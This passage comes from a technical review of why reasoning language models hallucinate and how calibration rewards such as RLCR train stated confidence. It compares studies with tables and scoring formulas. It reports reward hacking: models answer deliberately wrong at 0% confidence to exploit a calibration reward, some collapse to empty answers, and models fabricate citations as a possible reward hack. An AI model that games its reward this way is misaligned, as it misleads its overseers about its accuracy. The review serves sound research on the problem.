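A month later, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, examined whether the way a model learns to reason affects how much it hallucinates. They sorted open models into three groups: those that had imitated example chains of thought and then gone through reinforcement learning, those that had only gone through reinforcement learning, and those that had only imitated examples. They compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart. The table gives nine of their twelve comparisons, with the counterpart's accuracy first.

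| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% / 28.5% | 76.8% / 79.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% / 6.7% | 61.1% / 65.1% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | GLM-Z1-32B | 8.4% / 9.0% | 68.1% / 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% / 1.8% | 45.4% / 15.5% |
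| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% / 5.9% | 54.5% / 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% / 5.9% | 64.1% / 58.5% |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% / 7.4% | 64.1% / 63.0% |
| Examples only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% / 3.9% | 63.2% / 47.2% |
| Examples only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8% / 5.2% | 60.6% / 62.3% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. But they measure accuracy, which counts a refusal the same as a false answer. By that measure, o3 would be an improvement on o1, since it got more questions right on both of OpenAI's tests. The study therefore can't settle the question that o3 raised, although the losses of 20 and 30 points on TriviaQA are large enough to show that some training seriously damages factual accuracy.

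The comparisons also use different kinds of baseline. For the models trained in only one way, the researchers used pretrained models prompted with three worked examples. For three of the four models with the full training, they used assistant models. One of those three, Qwen3-32B, was compared with itself with thinking switched off, which tests the effect of thinking, not training. Only the fourth, GLM-Z1-32B, was compared with a pretrained model, and its gains are small. The choice of baseline matters for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which lost a point on TriviaQA here but gained a point when Yoon and colleagues compared it with the assistant version of Qwen2.5.

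To look for causes, Yao and colleagues had another model check the wrong answers for two faults. The first, which they call flaw repetition, is when a model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one invented quotation until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer. The second fault is a mismatch between the chain of thought and the answer. When asked who founded the jazz group Red Hot Peppers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought but answered "Fred Hager".

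On SimpleQA, flaw repetition appeared in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and 5.6% of GLM-Z1-32B's, while mismatches appeared in 4.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Both faults were more common in DeepMath-Zero, the model with the worse training, but together they appeared in less than a quarter of its wrong answers. An endless loop also differs from a hallucination because the user never receives a false claim.

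The study's evidence on calibration is mixed. The researchers measured confidence by agreement among ten samples. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B but rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero. DeepMath-Zero's accuracy dropped by 20 points, which could explain the rise. Qwen3-14B is a more convincing case of harm, because its ECE rose by 0.073, to 0.183, while its accuracy improved slightly.

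Yao and colleagues also report that probes of the models' internal activations became worse at predicting right answers after only one kind of training. This result looks like a mistake, because nearly all the published probe accuracies are identical to the models' own TriviaQA accuracies. One of them is 15.5%, and a probe with that accuracy would be right 84.5% of the time if every prediction were reversed.

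Their final test weakens the simple explanation that training overwrites stored facts by changing the weights too much. GLM-Z1-32B's weights changed far more than those of any other model measured, yet its accuracy rose. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed least, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell sharply. Because the researchers compared released models rather than training their own, differences in data or training length could explain the pattern just as well as the order of the stages could. The study did not include OpenAI's models.

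### Errors that pretraining makes likely

Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech offered a broader explanation that covers all language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that learning to predict text makes some false statements likely, and that common benchmarks then give developers little reason to remove them. *Nature* published the work in May 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

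The first part of the argument links producing statements to the easier task of judging them. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. A pretrained model can sort this mixture if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

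err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how much probability the statements above the cutoff have under the model and in the training text. It should be small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions. The middle term is small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly should then make false statements at least about 20% of the time.

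Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can only memorize it. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The link between facts seen once and errors comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the data are the only mention of a person's birthday, about a fifth of further statements would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A model that imitates the text will produce dates for these people too, in the same confident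 style but with no basis for them.

The proof assumes training data without errors, and real data would lead to more errors. It also implies that a pretrained model that never errs must be badly calibrated, but "calibrated" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. δ measures how closely a model reproduces the frequencies of text, at a single cutoff. A model that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing no longer reproduces those frequencies, but it can still state accurate confidence in the answers it gives. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for pretrained models.

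Reasoning helps with some of the other errors they discuss. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

### Why guessing wins

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when pretraining has left it able only to guess. The second part of the argument is that most benchmarks reward guessing instead. Like the usual RLVR reward, they give points only for right answers, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

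Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair response containing a false claim. The researchers expect separate hallucination tests to have little effect while models that guess do better on nearly all other tests. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, because the benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

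OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two models with similar accuracy but very different error rates on SimpleQA. The o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The small GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If the two models knew the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's additional answers were correct.

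Both are reasoning models, so reasoning does not automatically make a model prone to guessing. Developers also seem able to reduce guessing without losing many right answers.

The incentive argument is consistent with o3's results but doesn't fully explain them. An accuracy test gives o3 credit for its additional right answers on PersonQA and doesn't penalize its additional wrong ones. But o1 was evaluated on much the same benchmarks, and it left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered. Explaining the difference would require evidence that OpenAI trained o3 harder on rewards for correct answers, or chose among versions of it more strictly by accuracy, and the system card contains no such evidence.

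### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t and an instruction to answer only above it. A right answer would still earn 1 point and "I don't know" 0, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

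from answering. This is positive when p is greater than t, negative when p is smaller and zero when they are equal, so answering pays only above the threshold.

With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The preprint lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer, while at 60% it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.9 gives 9, and a threshold of 0 gives no penalty, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

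The next table scores the results above at three of these thresholds, in points per 100 questions. The models were not told of any penalty and might have answered differently if they had been, so the scores describe only their default behaviour.

| Test and model | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 26 | −40 |
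| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | −12 | −108 |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |

On PersonQA, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the threshold is below about 41%. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini at a threshold of only 4%. At a threshold of 75%, every model in the table scores lower than a model that answers nothing.

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and some AI evaluations do too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that answer from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%. The penalty isn't in the instructions the products receive, so the test measures how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because with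 a hidden penalty a model's score depends on whether its developer happened to guess the examiner's preference. They also want this rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

For this to work, models have to respond to a threshold in the prompt, and an earlier attempt to train one to do so failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO. If 4 of 16 responses are right and 12 are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty, which is meant to determine how cautious the model is, affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and those were rare.

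He and colleagues left out the division and kept the rewards for high thresholds from growing too large. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests obscure facts, even their 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, the same as after ordinary RLVR. It declined more questions and so made fewer errors, but it could not pick out the few answers it had right.

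### Do scoreboards really drive the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on an accuracy test, but they do not measure how strongly such tests shape the models that developers build. The incentive to guess could reach models in at least two ways. The RLVR reward builds it into training, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that benchmarks can also influence which versions developers release. Yet developers can resist this pressure, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions in a year when accuracy dominated the leaderboards.

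The best direct test so far concerns invented citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) publicly registered predictions, then gave 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve open models at various stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for sources raised that rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

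We would expect this if training rewards answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, and it was not, even with three more models in the analysis. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they do not have. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause.

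Proof would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of the field, calls for randomized experiments of this kind that measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary refusals on the same questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that rewarding appropriate abstention can change behaviour a good deal on unanswerable questions, and other researchers have trained models with penalties for wrong answers. These experiments make it plausible that rewards matter, but they don't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmarks.

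*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more radical objection. It argues that better scoring can't help because a language model has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks a basis, so abstention becomes one more pattern of words to reproduce. The SimpleQA comparison counts against this. The small GPT-5 model was right on 46% of the questions it answered, and o4-mini's results suggest that the questions the GPT-5 model declined were much harder for a model of that kind. A model with no information about its own knowledge would have lost right answers in proportion to its refusals. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, the results for He and colleagues' models nearly fit the objection.

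OpenAI adds that it can be easier for a model to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Would users accept it?

The most practical objection is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to whatever they ask and would leave a model that often declined to answer. He adds that judging whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, which matters to a company serving a mass market.

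A refusal rate like gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52% overstates how often people would meet a refusal, because SimpleQA was built from questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The threshold is also adjustable, so someone who wants a best guess for a pub quiz could set it at zero and a pharmacist could set it at 95%. He and colleagues' model answers or declines within a single response, so it needs no extra compute for repeated sampling. None of this shows that users would be content with the refusals, and a company competing for their attention could still find that confident wrong answers hurt its business less than honest refusals.

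A threshold may also give the user too little information. An answer given at t = 0.75 means that the model puts its chance of being right above 75%, but the user can't tell 76% from 99%. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is, and that people signal doubt in other ways, such as hedging or leaving out a detail. For example, "sometime in autumn" may be a more useful reply about a birthday than either a date or a refusal. They defend their approach by arguing that numerical confidence sounds unnatural in conversation and that a rule with three outcomes is easy to add to existing tests.

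Asking at many thresholds recovers the missing detail. If a model answers at every threshold up to 0.8 and declines above it, its confidence is in effect 80%. The scores add up neatly as well. Multiply the points at each threshold by 1 − t, which does not change when answering pays, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the highest threshold at which the model still answers. Adding up the points over all thresholds and doubling the total gives

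2 ∫₀ᶜ (z − t) dt = 2zc − c² = z − (c − z)²

The last expression is the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. A test that used every threshold would therefore reward both accuracy and calibration. The same formula already serves as a training reward for models that state their confidence as a number, as He and colleagues note.

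## Rewarding calibrated confidence alongside correct answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the last formula above as a training reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It then receives

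R = z − (c − z)²

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second is a penalty for poor calibration.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

The two terms could conceivably conflict. A model can avoid any calibration penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, so training might teach it to do that.

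Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The model earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong, so on average it earns

p · [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) · c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The term (c − p)² is zero when the stated confidence c equals p and positive otherwise, so for any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating p. That reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

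Under RLCR, an answer with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, but about −0.33 (0.09 − 0.65²) if it states 95%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives 0, so an honest attempt still scores higher, though only slightly when the model is very uncertain. A guess with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.0025 at 5% stated confidence, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary reward, so RLCR gives a model little incentive to guess well about obscure facts.

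The proof establishes only which behaviour earns the most reward, but MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) presents it as a guarantee of accurate and well-calibrated models. Training may not find the highest-reward behaviour, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already sometimes produces.

The proof also depends on the squared error. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With this score added to the reward for correctness, a model still does best by reporting its confidence in a given answer honestly, but it may earn more by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. The table shows the average reward for an honest model under RLCR, under the logarithmic version, and under squared error with no reward for correctness.

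| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Squared error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 0%, deliberately wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the logarithmic version gives a model that reports its true confidence an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

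A correct answer given with low confidence receives a larger calibration penalty than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. At every confidence level, the reward for being correct must be at least as large as this extra penalty, or the wrong answer would score higher. With squared error, the extra penalty is at most 1, so the reward of 1 is just enough to offset it. With the logarithmic score, the extra penalty at confidence c is ln((1 − c)/c), which is 4.6 at 1% confidence and grows without limit as c approaches zero.

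Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt also allowed it to give, with 0% confidence, the answer "−1", which was always wrong. A model trained with the logarithmic version chose "−1" almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration scores and 0% accuracy. A model trained with RLCR made real predictions and got 34.4% right.

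The logarithmic version did not collapse on ordinary questions, reaching 59.5% accuracy on the question set HotpotQA, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. The game's prompt described the exploit, which made it easy to find, whereas a model answering ordinary questions would have to find it by chance.

### Rewarding confidence alone

If a reward ignores correctness (last column of the table), an honest model earns less than one that gives a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, unless the honest model is completely certain. Two earlier methods used such rewards.

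Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, first trained Mistral-7B on examples that stated a confidence and explained the reasons for doubt. They took the confidence from agreement among 100 sampled responses, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations by comparing responses that disagreed. They then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − 2(z − c)²

A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns the full 1 point, as does a right answer given with 100% confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, earns only 0.58 on average. A model could therefore score higher by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, but accuracy did not collapse. The reinforcement learning stage changed it by no more than about one percentage point on four of the six test sets and raised it by six or seven points on the other two.

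The same stage lowered the reported ECE on all six sets, for example from 0.370 to 0.356 on HotpotQA. But Xu and colleagues' formula for ECE averages the gap between confidence and correctness, |z − c|, over individual answers without grouping them, which favours overconfidence. If 70% of a model's answers are right, it scores 0.42 by stating 70% confidence every time and 0.30 by stating 100%, even though a lower score is supposed to mean better calibration. Their figures are therefore not comparable with ECE figures elsewhere and are weak evidence of better calibration.

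In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only how a model states its confidence, from 0 to 10, after it has written its answer. The answer stays fixed, so the model can't gain reward by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting low confidence. The reward is the logarithmic score, with limits that keep it finite.

They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and compared it with other ways of obtaining confidence:

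| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 62.2% | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe of internal activations | 59.3% | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence after training | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The trained model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among ten samples, with a fraction of the computation. The benefits of training transferred less well to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639 but ECE did not improve.

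Damani and colleagues argue that rewarding calibration alone can reduce accuracy. When they took a model that had finished RLVR and trained everything it wrote with squared error alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. This result doesn't apply to Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, which never trains the answer. When Damani and colleagues likewise restricted the reward to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA.

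The restricted version had an AUROC of 0.53 there, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained with RLVR may be a poor starting point, because that training can narrow the range of its outputs. This seems plausible, since *Rewarding Doubt* achieved strong discrimination starting from an assistant model, although on a different task.

### Training with missing evidence

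Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text, two of which are normally needed to answer the question. They kept both for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

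They used GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, and He and colleagues later left it out too when training models to follow thresholds. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) had trained models to predict random events and traced their severe overconfidence to this division.

For comparison, the researchers trained models with ordinary RLVR and estimated their confidence by asking the model for a number, averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens, training a simple probe on the model's activations, and training a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether each answer was right. The table gives results for the models trained on HotpotQA. The last three columns show averages over six other datasets.

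| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
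| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower than RLVR's, within the margin of error of about 3 points. Its ECE was far lower, but RLVR's token probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well. A user with a record of which past answers were correct could recalibrate those probabilities and remove much of their ECE, so on the training task RLCR mainly saves users that work. RLCR did rank answers better on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no alternative exceeded 0.60.

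The HotpotQA figures come from 1,000 questions that kept all the necessary evidence. On 500 test questions with evidence removed in the same way as in training, RLCR's AUROC rose to 0.80 and its ECE was 0.08. The higher AUROC makes sense because a model can often detect that the paragraphs don't contain the answer.

### Does ordinary training harm calibration?

Damani and colleagues' results on ordinary reinforcement learning are more mixed than their conclusion that it hurts calibration, or Puri's statement to MIT News that it "actively hurts it." The next table compares models before and after ordinary RLVR, including two more models that the researchers trained on HotpotQA.

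| Model and test | Accuracy, before / after | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% / 63.0% | 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 53.3% / 53.9% | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1% / 72.9% | 0.39 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.47 |
| Same model, five other datasets | 47.8% / 52.5% | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
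| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 16.4% / 61.7% | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 47.8% / 50.8% | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1% / 62.7% | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 62.8% / 65.5% | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.62 |

After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE improved on that dataset and worsened on the others. A single change in confidence can explain both results. Before training, the model's average confidence, estimated by adding its ECE to its accuracy, was about 93% on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. After training, it was nearly 100% on all of them. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points and confidence by only 7, so ECE fell. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the added confidence increased ECE.

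AUROC fell to 0.50 because answers can't be ranked by confidence when the model gives them all near-certain scores. The loss was small, since the model's confidence had ranked its answers only slightly better than chance before training. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training changed ECE very little and did not lower AUROC.

The way the researchers asked for confidence may also explain part of the apparent harm. They told the untrained model to consider its confidence before stating it, but for the RLVR model they appended a sentence to the finished answer for it to complete with a number. When they instead prompted the RLVR model to write an analysis of its uncertainty first, its ECE on the six other datasets was 0.39, slightly better than the untrained model's 0.40.

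These models also reasoned very briefly, with the RLVR model averaging 92 tokens on HotpotQA. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that consider and reject alternatives at length, which Yoon and colleagues found to be better calibrated on trivia.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 outside HotpotQA combines very different results:

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLVR / RLCR | ECE, RLVR / RLCR | AUROC, RLVR / RLCR |
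|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% / 12.1% | 0.88 / 0.34 | 0.50 / 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% / 60.8% | 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% / 91.3% | 0.09 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.73 |
| GPQA | 39.5% / 41.5% | 0.60 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% / 45.4% | 0.61 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% / 86.3% | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.74 |

On CommonsenseQA, RLVR had the better ECE only because the questions were easy enough to nearly justify its constant certainty. RLCR was much better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but it was too cautious. If RLCR was underconfident at every confidence level on CommonsenseQA and overconfident at every level on SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% and 46% respectively, a difference of only 15 percentage points, while its accuracy differed by 79. The model had learned to lower its confidence on harder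 questions, but by much too little.

SimpleQA is the most relevant test for obscure facts. One question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud). The RLVR model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and noted in its analysis that this was not a well-known figure in the field. Both names were wrong, but the RLCR answer would give a user some warning. Since the two models' accuracy was almost the same, RLCR made about as many false statements as RLVR, only with lower confidence.

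Training on mathematics helped less with such facts. The RLCR model trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.52 on SimpleQA, hardly better than chance, and an ECE of 0.54. It did better on the more familiar facts in TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.10.

This model's analyses of its own solutions were often generic. In a problem about five friends watching films, it miscounted the overlaps and then gave the question's wording as a reason for doubt. To get more specific analyses, Damani and colleagues first trained another version on 500 examples of DeepSeek-R1 checking the untrained model's solutions step by step, then started reinforcement learning. On mathematics, this warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, the same as the separate classifier's.

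Accuracy on the five other datasets, however, was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The researchers read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned in training on numerical answers, not from forgetting, as the researchers had first suspected. The instruction also reduced the warm-up's benefits outside mathematics, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.62 and ECE rising from 0.18 to 0.21.

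### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues tested each model with and without this analysis to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Model | Tokens on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
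| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward made much more difference than the analysis. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by 0.03, while the model trained with RLCR had an ECE 0.28 lower even when it skipped the analysis. The RLCR model could mostly do without analyses after training, but it had written them throughout training, so it is still unclear whether a model would learn as well without ever writing them.

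The researchers also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers to predict correctness from the outputs of either the RLVR model or the RLCR model, with the stated confidence removed from the latter. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR outputs, while those with 7 billion did about equally well with both. The larger classifiers could apparently detect signs of error in the solution itself, and the analysis seems to make these signs explicit for the smaller ones.

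Rewarding abstention instead of stated confidence worked less well. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining. Under this scheme, answering earns more on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A single threshold like this gives a model no incentive to distinguish 55% confidence from 95%. When they told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA.

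### Votes and rival answers

A model that can rank its own answers can also use the ranking to choose among them. In an ordinary majority vote, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. A confidence-weighted vote instead counts each response in proportion to its stated confidence. Suppose three responses give 1912, with confidences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 1921, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. The answer 1912 wins the majority vote, but 1921 wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.7.

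Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, this weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote, taking the answer with the highest confidence, or weighting by the probability of the generated text. This is evidence that the stated confidences carry information about individual responses. If the model gave every answer to a question the same confidence, whether 100% or lower, all the votes would have equal weight.

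The researchers also had the model write several analyses of a single answer and averaged the confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the confidences were usually close together. The confidences varied more when the model solved the question from scratch each time, as they should if they depend on the particular solution.

Asking a model the same question several times also tests whether its confidence is consistent. If only one answer can be right, the probabilities of the different answers can't add up to more than 1. A model that says "French" with 70% confidence in one response and "Italian" with 60% in another must be overconfident about at least one of them. The researchers averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the totals for RLCR clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, they often exceeded 1, but by less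 than the totals for RLVR did.

Passing this test does not show that a model is well calibrated, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer at 100% confidence also has a total of 1. A follow-up on Qwen3-8B shows that a total of 1 can cause errors. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to write three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

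On HotpotQA with evidence removed, all three of the model's answers were wrong more than 70% of the time, so its confidences in them should usually have added up to much less than 1. They still tended to add up to 1, even after training. The ECE for the model's first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for an RLCR model that gave only one answer.

### What the confidence refers to

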